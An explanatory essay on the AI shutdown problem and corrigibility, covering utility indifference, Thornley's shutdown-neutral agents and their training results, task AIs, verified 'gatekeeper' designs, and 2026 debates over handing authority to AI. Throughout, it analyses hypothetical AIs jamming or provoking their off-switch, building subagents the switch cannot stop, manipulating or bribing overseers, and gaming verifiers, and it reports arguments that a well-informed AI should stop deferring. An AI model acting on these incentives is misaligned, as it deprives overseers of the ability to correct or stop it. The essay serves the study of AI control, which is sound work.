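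Critics who accept the reply about the true function still think that uncertainty contributes less than its supporters had hoped. The supporters had wanted a correctable AI so that they wouldn't need a learning rule that gets human values right after unlimited evidence. If the switch works only when such a rule is in place, it can't replace the rule. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Ryan Carey that an AI with mistaken assumptions about people's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework that was supposed to prevent such resistance.

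The critics accept that uncertainty may still be useful, because an AI may take a long time to run out of things to learn, and cognitive science might advance quickly enough to give each new AI a good enough model of what people want. This is more encouraging for a series of replaceable AIs than for a sovereign launched once. If designers had a rule that could learn human values, they could run it first and inspect what it had learned before giving the result to a superintelligence, which would again mean examining a proposed goal before launch.

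Others think that a well-informed AI ought to stop deferring. People contradict themselves, change their minds and sometimes lie, and an AI that is learning from them will eventually notice. To accept correction forever, they argue, a rational agent would have to ignore this evidence. An AI that understands human values at least as well as people do should therefore treat their objections as more data. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is concerned with whether an AI would shut down when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, and likewise doesn't assume that it should shut down whenever someone asks.

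The toddler in the car shows that they have a point. But as Neth says, whether Rob's refusal to defer looks sensible from outside depends on Rob's initial beliefs. Choosing those beliefs correctly is presumably about as hard as writing down the right goal, which uncertainty was meant to make unnecessary. An AI that had learned human values and one that had learned something else would both be confident, and both would say that people had nothing left to teach them.

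The program that reads Fred's wishes from a potted plant is a case of the second kind. It may be very unsure what the leaves will do next and try to learn more. But if Fred runs towards the switch, shouting, it has no reason to stop unless it treats his shouting as evidence about the leaves. Fred could stop it only if it had a reason to leave the switch alone that didn't depend on its beliefs about its goal.

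## Override through indifference to the switch

An AI might leave its switch alone because it has nothing to gain by interfering. If it expects the same utility whether or not the switch is pressed, it has no reason to stop anyone from reaching it, even if its goal is wrong and it is certain of that goal. Unlike an AI that defers out of uncertainty, it doesn't need to believe that people know something it doesn't.

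### Compensation for being shut down

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest hint of defection. An AI that planned to defect would normally take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person first. If it valued being blown up as highly as defecting successfully, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

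Let N be the AI's normal utility function, and S a function that rewards it for shutting down. The AI then maximizes

N, if nobody presses the switch, and
S + θ, if somebody does,

where θ = E[N | no press] − E[S | press]. The correction θ gives the AI what it would have expected without a press and takes away what it expects from shutting down. Both expectations depend on what the AI does before the press.

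Suppose an AI that builds houses expects an N of 100 if it keeps working, and there is a 50% chance of a press. For 5 points' worth of effort, it can jam the switch, which lowers the chance to 10%, or provoke people, which raises it to 90%. The last three columns give its expected utility with a fixed reward of 10 for shutting down, with a fixed reward of 200, and with the correction:

| Action | Chance of a press | Reward of 10 | Reward of 200 | Correction |
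|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50% | 55 | 150 | 100 |
| Jam it | 10% | 86.5 | 105.5 | 95 |
| Provoke a press | 90% | 18.5 | 189.5 | 95 |

The AI jams the switch if the reward for shutdown is too low and provokes people into pressing it if the reward is too high. Soares and colleagues warn that an AI with too high a reward might do deliberate harm to get itself shut down. A fixed reward of 100 would work here, but only until the AI's prospects changed. If it won a lottery, it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown. The correction θ instead changes with the AI's prospects. After the switch is pressed, θ is a fixed sum that nothing the AI does can alter, so the AI does what S favors and shuts down.

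The switch could also give the AI a new goal. In the version that Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes, an AI that changes from goal u to goal v gets

v − E[v | change] + E[u | no change].

If the AI expected 100 points from its old goal u and expects 30 from its new goal v, it receives 70 extra points, so it loses nothing by the change. People could then replace a sovereign's mistaken goal without giving up the whole project. In Yudkowsky's terms, though, such a switch would be a steering wheel, which he forbids.

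### What the AI does when it sees the press coming

Soares and colleagues prove that, before anyone presses the switch, the corrected AI ranks its actions by E[N | no press]. It therefore behaves exactly like an AI that has the normal goal and is sure nobody will ever press the switch.

The AI doesn't have to believe that the button will never be pushed. Armstrong rejected giving it this belief, partly because the concept is hard to define and partly because false beliefs in a superintelligence could have unpredictable effects. His method changes only what the AI values. The AI may know exactly when Fred will press the button, so the designers don't have to hide any fact from it, as they would have to when deleting concern about a veto.

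Indifference to the switch deals with one form of anticipation. Unlike the system that proposed a milder drug to get past the judge, an indifferent system has no reason to disguise its plans. It starts drugging people, they see what it is doing, and they press the switch. People can therefore still learn something about the system's goal from whether the switch is pressed.

The drawback is that the AI doesn't prepare for the switch to be pressed either. Armstrong shows that if it can gain 10 points today or 11 next week, it will wait for the 11, even if it knows that its goal will change tomorrow and it will never collect them. It would also bet at terrible odds that nobody will press the switch, and it will sacrifice any amount of what it will value later for a tiny gain now. If people planned to change a sovereign's goal from pleasure to health, it might spend the day before the change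 using up everything their health would depend on.

### The requirements of 2015

Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it at least tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and keeps itself correctable as it changes and builds new systems. To study this in miniature, they set five requirements for a utility function that governs a shutdown switch, and then test indifference against them:

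| Requirement | Does indifference meet it? |
|---|---|
| The AI shuts down after a press | Yes |
| It has no incentive to prevent a press | Only in part |
| It has no incentive to cause a press | Only in part |
| It builds subagents and successors only if they obey the switch too | No |
| Otherwise it pursues its normal goal | Yes, but as though nobody will ever press |

The clearest failure concerns subagents. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that is writing software to run the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines stop when somebody presses the switch would lower the AI's score on N from 100 to 99.9. If the AI leaves this feature out, the machines will keep running after a press, which S rates at −1,000. But the correction then becomes 100 + 1,000, so the AI still gets 100 after a press. It therefore builds machines that the switch can't stop, however small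 the saving and however great the damage.

The minus sign in θ causes this, because it compensates the AI for anything that makes shutdown go badly. The LessWrong entry *utility indifference* calls a similar formula flawed and cites the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Designers also can't simply tell the AI to preserve the switch above all else. Soares and colleagues expect that it would then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

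They say that Armstrong's version avoids this failure, but Armstrong is less confident. He accepts that an indifferent AI might build subagents without the mechanism for changing their values, or dismantle the button if it needed raw materials. He concludes that indifference must be combined with more active measures. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets the goal of an AI that wants to preserve the switch but wants neither to prevent a press nor to cause one.

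### Pressing the switch after bad news

The other failures arise because a press can carry information. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss gives the AI an N of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the AI only watches the toss, it expects 5. But it can build an arm that presses the switch whenever the coin lands tails. Nobody else will press the switch, so if it stays unpressed, the coin must have landed heads. The expected value of N given no press is then 10, and the correction gives the AI 10 after tails as well, so it builds the arm.

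The same reasoning applies if the good outcome is extremely unlikely. The AI may gamble on that outcome and arrange to be shut down unless it wins. If it can't reach the switch, it may commit to doing something destructive whenever it loses, so that people press the switch.

The AI also has the opposite incentive, to stop people from pressing after good news. This is the more serious problem for an override, since people are supposed to press when the AI is succeeding at the wrong thing. If an AI realized that the programmers would try to shut it down whenever it got something it valued highly, it would have an incentive to change the programmers.

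Armstrong's 2010 formula could partly fix this. It places a random event between the switch and the AI, such as a quantum measurement that almost always lets the shutdown signal through. The AI values each world in which the signal gets through as highly as worlds with the same history in which it is blocked. If the coin lands tails and the switch is pressed, the AI gets the value it would have had if the signal had been blocked, which is 0, so it gains nothing from the arm. But the AI still acts as though the signal will be blocked, so it continues to take bad gambles.

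Indifference looks more useful for a limited AI than for a sovereign. If an AI runs a single building site, people can guard the switch and inspect the software that the AI writes for its cranes. A sovereign with an open-ended goal may rebuild the whole world, largely through subagents and successors. The switch, its wiring and the people beside it would all be in the way, and an indifferent AI wouldn't sacrifice any of its goal to spare them.

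Shutdown is also hard to define for a machine that is already acting in the world. Soares and colleagues ask whether an AI should give up control of its machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or first dismantle what it has started, which could keep parts of it running for days. If a sovereign AI ran the food supply, stopping it abruptly could itself be a disaster.

Finally, the indifference has to survive self-improvement. Armstrong expects an AI to keep its indifference unless it has some outside reason not to, such as another agent's threat to blow up every AI that is indifferent in this way. He admits he hasn't proved this.

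### No preference about how long to run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from the idea that an AI shouldn't compare a short life with a long one at all. He calls a possible life of the AI, from its start to its shutdown, a trajectory. In the 2025 form of his proposal, designers train an agent to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

1. The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
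2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" here refers only to behavior. An agent prefers one option if it reliably picks that option, and has no preference if it picks at random.

This differs from Armstrong's indifference, which makes two expected utilities equal. If an agent is exactly indifferent between making 5 paperclips in a short life and 8 in a long one, a ninth paperclip will make it prefer the long life. No number of extra paperclips will make a POST agent prefer the long life. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning no single scale ranks all its options.

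John Wentworth's post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why a good switch seems to require this. Let A₁ and A₂ be outcomes in which nobody presses the switch, and B one in which somebody does. People want the AI to work to turn A₁ into the better A₂, but they don't want it to use any resources to move between B and either A₁ or A₂. If it valued B equally with both A₁ and A₂, it would have to value A₁ and A₂ equally too, so it would have no reason to turn A₁ into A₂.

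A deployed agent rarely chooses a definite trajectory, since almost anything it does leaves some chance of an early or a late shutdown. Thornley argues that a competent POST agent will then be neutral, which means that it never pays to make one length more likely than another. A test question in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) shows what this involves. An AI is drafting a speech for a mayor and can spend time on making an early shutdown less likely, but the speech will suffer:

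| Choice | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the timing alone | 60% | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| Pay to change it | 30% | 3 | 8 | 6.5 |

An ordinary maximizer accepts a worse speech to change the timing, because 6.5 is more than 6. A neutral agent considers each length separately, and it leaves the timing alone because that gives a better speech whether shutdown comes early or late.

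When one option is better for some lengths and worse for others, Thornley wants the agent to choose the option X with the highest

Σ u(X | l),

where the sum runs over all possible lengths l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in it. The agent behaves roughly as a person might who was certain that nothing could change their chance of dying at any moment.

Thornley argues that such an agent can still be useful. Suppose one plan earns its user $1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. The agent adds what each plan earns if it is shut down early to what the plan earns if it keeps running. The first plan scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it chooses the second. It would also wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing a road. Only the shutdown signal ends a trajectory, so getting wrecked would make the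 robot's trajectory worse but not shorter.

### Training agents to be neutral

The training method places an agent in the same situation many times without letting it remember its earlier choices, and pays it less for a length that it has already chosen often. The reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (what it collected / the most it could have collected).

Here λ is a number below 1, i is the number of the current round, k is the number of available lengths, and a is how many times the agent chose its current length in earlier rounds. With λ at 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long one in the first two rounds can get at most 0.9 by choosing it again, but 1.11 by switching. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, its best strategy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as possible within it.

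*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) first tried this on simple agents that collected coins in small grids. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural networks and tested them on new grids, each containing a button that delayed shutdown. An agent's neutrality score is 0 if it always chooses the same run length and 1 if it splits its choices evenly between two. Agents with ordinary training scored 0, while those trained with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the algorithm. Agents with the new reward also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for the others. The researchers suspect that the randomness kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

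The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two fairly small language models and includes 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech. The models had trained only on choices between definite trajectories, so these questions tested whether neutrality carried over to a new kind of choice.

| Model | Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | Questions on which paying was the likeliest choice |
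|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 23% | 0% |

The training clearly changed the models in the intended direction, but a 23% chance of interfering is still high for an override. If the opportunities to interfere were independent, a system with that chance would get through ten of them without interfering only about 7% of the time. A system that always took its most likely option would interfere much less often. In the test, the models chose between written options and had no real power to resist.

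### The cost of ignoring survival

Thorstad objects that such agents incur a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety. He compares them to someone who argues that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. This person overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, a POST agent does its best for each trajectory length and ignores how its choices affect the length.

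In a grid offering 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one, an agent that chose each length half the time would average 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would collect 100. The loss grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Both agents get the maximum usefulness score, because it measures performance only within the chosen length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't what people usually mean by useful. They argue that agents facing uncertain lengths could still be useful in the ordinary sense, and plan to test this.

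Ignoring survival also makes an agent reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 legally, with a 1% chance of being shut down straight away, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of the same. If it survives, it earns another $100. Working earns $100 on average and stealing only $3. But stealing earns a dollar more than working whether or not the agent is shut down, so the neutral agent steals, even if it knows that this will probably get it shut down.

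Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft. They would only have to get its neutrality right on the first try, and could correct everything else later. This would be a great improvement on a single irreversible launch, and it would work even for an agent whose only goal was paperclips. The reply is more convincing for a bookkeeping agent than for a sovereign, whose first reckless act might leave nobody able to retrain it.

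Thorstad also doubts that the tax is necessary. His dog drops things it wants to eat when asked, and he argues that an AI that cared about people's wishes might likewise shut down on request. He writes that the dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". This argument may be reasonable for an AI whose values are roughly right, but an override is also needed in case the AI's concern for people is what went wrong.

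### Trading one press for another

Wentworth thinks that even if designers manage to give an AI incomplete preferences, those preferences will tend to complete themselves. Suppose that people would press the switch in 30 of 100 possible situations. Of the other 70, half lead to A₁ and half to the better A₂. The AI arranges for a press in 20 of the situations that would have led to A₁. It also prevents a press in 20 of the original 30 and steers those to A₂.

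| | Press (B) | No press, worse outcome (A₁) | No press, better outcome (A₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without interference | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| With interference | 30 | 15 | 55 |

The chance of a press is still 30%, so the AI hasn't favored running over shutting down. But the switch now works against people's wishes in 40 of the 100 situations. Wentworth calls this "trammelling". It requires the AI to predict when people will press, so it would be easier for a superintelligence than for a simple agent. He notes that it is easy to give stable incomplete preferences to an agent that isn't very smart, but difficult to do so without severely limiting the agent's abilities or its surroundings.

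Thornley answered in the comments that resisting shutdown nearly always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. A neutral agent therefore already prefers not to resist, and trammelling can create preferences only where there were none; it can't reverse existing ones. Wentworth was fairly optimistic that a solution could be found, but said choosing a different decision rule wouldn't be enough by itself.

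The cost of resisting shutdown may be too small to protect people from a sovereign. Thornley concedes that a neutral agent may sometimes arrange in advance to resist shutdown if it receives good news. In his example, the agent can build a robot before a coin toss decides whether a long run will be profitable, and the robot will resist for it if the result is favorable. Summed over lengths, the agent's score rises from 4.5 to about 5.3 if the robot is free. Building a robot that costs $1 would lower the score to about 3.3, so the agent doesn't build it. But the $1 matters only because the agent stands to gain just a few dollars, and the price of a robot would be negligible to a sovereign with a planet's resources at stake.

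He also accepts that an agent might block its switch by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of it, and suggests installing several independent switches. Some of them would probably stay usable if the agent built one factory, but none would if it covered the Earth with factories.

A commenter on Wentworth's post raised a problem that would remain even if the AI never touched the switch. An AI that makes money for its owner might persuade the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. It could be just making money, or it could be bribing its owner not to turn it off. Another commenter thought people could tell which by looking inside the AI to see whether it had considered the effect on the switch. Nearly everything a sovereign AI did for people would affect how willing they were to stop it.

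## One final check or many smaller ones

Vetoes and switches are hard to design partly because a sovereign AI takes on everything at once. People could instead give an AI one limited job, look at the result and decide whether to give it another. Each decision would matter less, and people could learn from a mistake before the next decision. In 2010 Yudkowsky saw little point in adding this kind of feedback to CEV, but he later recommended limited jobs for the first advanced AI.

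### Driving at 250 miles per hour

In the 2010 discussion where Yudkowsky suggested the donors' veto, another reader was troubled by the apparent plan to perfect CEV and then impose it, and wanted a system that took feedback from the people whose lives it was trying to improve. Yudkowsky answered that people feel safer driving than flying because they feel in control, although driving is far more dangerous per mile. He thought many would also feel more comfortable with a genie that took orders, until they died.

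He added that feedback is only information. An AI receiving it observes how people behave and revises some of its beliefs, and it could predict most of what it would learn. If it is 99% sure that people will approve of a plan, their answer provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average, so there seems little point in waiting for it.

But the 99% comes from the AI's own model of people, and asking them is a way to find out whether that model is wrong. If the AI is 99% sure how people will answer each of 100 questions, it should be wrong about one. If they surprise it 30 times, its model is faulty. The programmers also need to hear about such surprises while they can still change the program, because a program that reads people's wishes from a potted plant may treat their complaints as irrelevant.

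The comparison with flying supports the reader's case more than Yudkowsky's. Passengers can trust an airplane without steering it partly because engineers have learned from many earlier flights, including crashes. Engineers would have no earlier runs of CEV to learn from, and the first run would affect everyone.

Yudkowsky did see one reason for an AI to ask people even when it can predict their decision. There may be things it shouldn't do until people have actually decided on them, because making the decision matters in itself.

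Another commenter compared a powerful AI to a car with automatic steering that travels at 250 mph, and argued that whether or not the builders trust the steering, they shouldn't let a human near the wheel at that speed. The car covers about 112 meters a second, so a driver who takes a second and a half to react would travel 168 meters first. That is a good argument against grabbing the wheel, but keeping people away from it won't save them if the steering is faulty, so the builders should test the steering at a lower speed first.

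One comment in the discussion granted that feedback could be meaningful if the AI changed the world no faster than people could take in. But the commenter didn't want to die of old age while an AI that could make people immortal waited for humanity's informed consent. The commenter then withdrew this example, since nearly everyone would agree to let the AI keep people alive until they had decided. Some other choices might not allow such a delay.

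People now make a similar argument about the speed of AI development. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) quotes Joe Benton, a researcher who had recently left Anthropic, warning that if companies carry on as they are, "you can't see the problems fast enough to fix them". In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI called for slower development of increasingly capable systems. President Trump said that any slowdown would only benefit China. A project that wants to go slowly enough to learn from feedback therefore has to worry about faster rivals.

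### A task AI first

Yudkowsky no longer considers CEV a suitable goal for anyone's first advanced AI. Arbital recommends starting with a task AI instead. CEV might be an acceptable goal for a project's second AI, if its makers are extremely confident they can give an AI a very complicated goal.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires an autonomous, open-ended mission, which is harder to make safe than a limited job. The goal is also hard to write down, because phrases like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" are complicated and depend on people's values. The programmers might have to build a system that can learn goals, use it to teach an AI to do what people mean, and then tell that AI to carry out CEV. If each of these three layers independently had a 90% chance of working the first time, the chance that all three would work would be about 73%.

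According to Arbital, a first attempt at CEV would therefore probably fail, unless the idea turns out to be formally simpler than it seems and there is an unusually long time to prepare. If advanced AI is 20 years away or less, Arbital recommends using a task AI for a relatively simple "pivotal act" that gets humanity out of immediate danger. People would agree in advance to try CEV next. In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky went further and said that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't attempt CEV, however long they deliberated.

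A task AI doesn't need a Last Judge in the original sense, because nobody has to approve the whole future. People who ask it to design a vaccine can test the vaccine and ask for another if it doesn't work. The project would still need a judge when it turned to CEV, but by then the immediate danger would be over, so a refusal would be less likely to let a careless rival launch first. The project would also have time to build the separate oracle that Bostrom wanted for previews.

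But a task AI also lets its owners steer it, which Yudkowsky forbade in 2004. They could choose tasks that increased their own power, and after the pivotal act they might see no reason to go on to CEV. Arbital suggests setting up commitments or checks and balances in advance so that whoever is in charge later still works on CEV, but these would have to bind people who might control the most powerful machine in the world.

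### A proof for every use

An AI may perform far too many actions for people to examine them all. At 30 seconds each, a person would need 83 hours to approve 10,000 actions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose leaving much of this work to mathematics. Their approach has three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings.
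2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it won't.

For a self-driving car, the world model covers the car's other parts, the weather and the behavior of other road users. The specification is a ranked set of rules. No AI output can take effect without the verifier's approval.

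Nobody has to understand how the AI works to check its proofs. The proofs may be too long for a person to read, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can verify them. Ordinary testing gives less assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testers evaluated ChatGPT in great detail for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks types of safety specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 1 is a pool of human judges who rely on their intuitions, which is close to a Last Judge. Level 7 covers everything people might want in every context, which is close to what CEV aims for. A system with a limited job needs a much less complete specification. For example, a machine that makes DNA to order needs a rule against producing dangerous pathogens, but it doesn't need a theory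 of what humanity ultimately wants.

The permission can also expire. After a fixed period, the AI must pass verification again, or its operations shut down or switch to a safe mode. In the meantime, monitors check whether the world model still fits what is happening. If it doesn't, a simpler backup system takes over, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. The builders of the 250-mph car can therefore hand the wheel to a backup that only has to follow a few basic safety rules, instead of to a passenger. A backup for a sovereign that ran the world's food supply would be much harder to design.

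In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require an AI agent to prove, before each action it takes through its tools, that the action will respect a contract. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip and a visa for a family. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. A program called the Airlock checks each proof and performs the action only if the proof is correct.

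The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that it meets the limit. The agent then requests a rating, which is 5, too low for the contract. Later the agent reads a fraudulent request to send the passport to an unknown address. The Airlock blocks this too, without having to recognize the fraud. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold even for a malicious agent, as long as the Airlock works and the tool descriptions are accurate.

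An agent can revise a rejected proof any number of times, with feedback from the Airlock on what was wrong. Unlimited retries and feedback would be dangerous with a Last Judge, but they are much safer here because no number of attempts will prove a false statement. The weak point is the hotel rating, which comes from an AI model that looks at photos and reviews. The Airlock records the model's first answer, so the agent can't get a better rating by asking about the same hotel again. But it might search through many bad hotels for one that the model overrates.

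### Where people give their approval

Neither approach requires a person to approve every action, which Ciliberto and colleagues think would defeat much of the purpose of delegating work. The family agrees to the contract at the start. When the agent proves that it has booked the trip and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again.

Dalrymple and colleagues also put most of the human decisions at the beginning. Ideally, society would deliberate about how much risk is acceptable, and the specification would reflect the result. Experts could audit the world model, and regulators could challenge its assumptions. This process is more open than having one person view the future in a sealed room. It also lets people argue about general rules without seeing a finished future they might want to alter for their own benefit.

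Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI program, which Dalrymple used to direct. The program's original aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper". In May 2026 its new director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that she thought timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The program now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It also moved £18 million from training AI models to building mathematical tools because general AI had advanced so quickly that better tools seemed more useful than specialized systems to operate them, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

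Ammann cites some evidence that verified software can withstand attack. In an American military research program, formally verified components held up against sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Proofs for larger systems have been very laborious, and she hopes AI can change that.

As machines do more of the proving, people's trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. Ammann wants AI to help people audit these by finding counterexamples, unusual cases and hidden assumptions. The auditors would then depend partly on a machine to choose what they see, like a judge whom an oracle guides through a forecast. They would be in a stronger position than the judge, though, because a counterexample is often easy to check once found. It would be harder for them to notice that an important counterexample was missing.

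### What repetition cannot fix

A proof about a world model is only as good as the model. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If the AI provably meets its specification for n steps according to the model, then Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that it will do so in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1%, this guarantee is 99% for 10 steps and 37% for 1,000. It is still 37% overall if the 1,000 steps are split into 100 separate uses. Splitting them helps only if people notice an error in one use and correct the model before the next.

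Engineers have often had that chance. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They use this to argue for theory over trial and error, but it also matters that society survived the collapses and could learn from them.

Repeating a check won't catch a mistake that every check shares. If the specification leaves out a kind of harm, for example, every check against it will miss that harm. If it measured people's well-being by how pleasantly they chatted, a drug that kept them chatting pleasantly but left them without wishes of their own would pass, even if every proof were correct.

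A long record of safe use can also be misleading. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a car that has driven a million miles without a test driver having to intervene probably fails less than once per million miles. But this holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers might become more aggressive once they got used to such cars. With an advanced AI, conditions might change because the AI itself grows more powerful. If it behaved well only because people could still correct it, 1,000 successful jobs would be poor evidence about the first job that let it escape correction. A corrigible design would reduce this danger, but designers would have to get corrigibility right first.

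The first dangerous job might come early. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine, as one application, an AI that designs geoengineering to stabilize the climate, and Russell's example of a permanently orange sky shows how a single use could do permanent harm. A pivotal act has the same difficulty, because an action large enough to get humanity out of danger may also be too large to undo. People would have to approve it based on a forecast, as a Last Judge would, but they would at least be judging one action with a stated purpose rather than everything that might ever happen.

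### Handing decisions to AI

By late 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were arguing publicly about how much authority to hand to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 25, cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They said some employees thought that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

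Supporters of this view argue that if self-driving cars are statistically safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Similarly, they say, once an AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it take control might be irrational or even unethical. Critics fear that this reasoning would gradually lead people to give up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

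Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

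Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He accused Axios of confusing an AI that governs society with one that completes a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his argument that even if autocracy led to better decisions, which he doubts, it would not be worth the loss of self-determination. He thinks this applies "word for word" to government by AI.

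The self-driving car example strongly supports handing over tasks that people can observe many times and take back. Its support for handing over government once and for all is much weaker, because there would be no record of earlier attempts to consult. Amodei's argument about self-determination would apply even with such a record. It resembles Yudkowsky's 2010 point that making a decision can matter in itself, even when an AI could have predicted it.

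Amodei and his critics seem to agree about a gradual handover of society's future. Castro notes that Altman called it a "terrible idea", which is close to Amodei's stated view. Amodei complained that some rivals talk about human control without substantially changing what they build. His own company faces a similar question about where to stop. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive models entirely on its own, but he didn't say where the limit should be. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that each version speeds up work on the next.

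The distinction between governing and completing tasks may also blur over time. A country might let AI systems run its power grid, then its hospitals and then its tax offices, with each decision reversible when it was made. After 20 years, there might be nobody who could run any of them without AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will stop understanding the systems that control finance and politics. Ammann asks whether institutions can absorb the new technology without losing the channels people use to keep those institutions working in their interest. A series of small approvals could thus lead to an irreversible handover that nobody voted on, whereas a Last Judge at least knows that the decision is final.

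### Auditors by the end of December

The checks that AI companies have agreed to are more modest. On December 3, 2026, officials from the Trump administration met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss an accord the companies had signed. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what they agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
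|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and prevent unexpected access to digital or technical systems |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

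The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Unlike a Last Judge, an auditor can return for each new model, compare it with the previous one and explain at length what is wrong. But the companies choose the auditors, and the commitments that Reuters lists don't give an auditor the power to stop a launch. The company will presumably decide what to do about any serious fault the auditor finds. That may be good enough for a model that the company can withdraw soon after launch.
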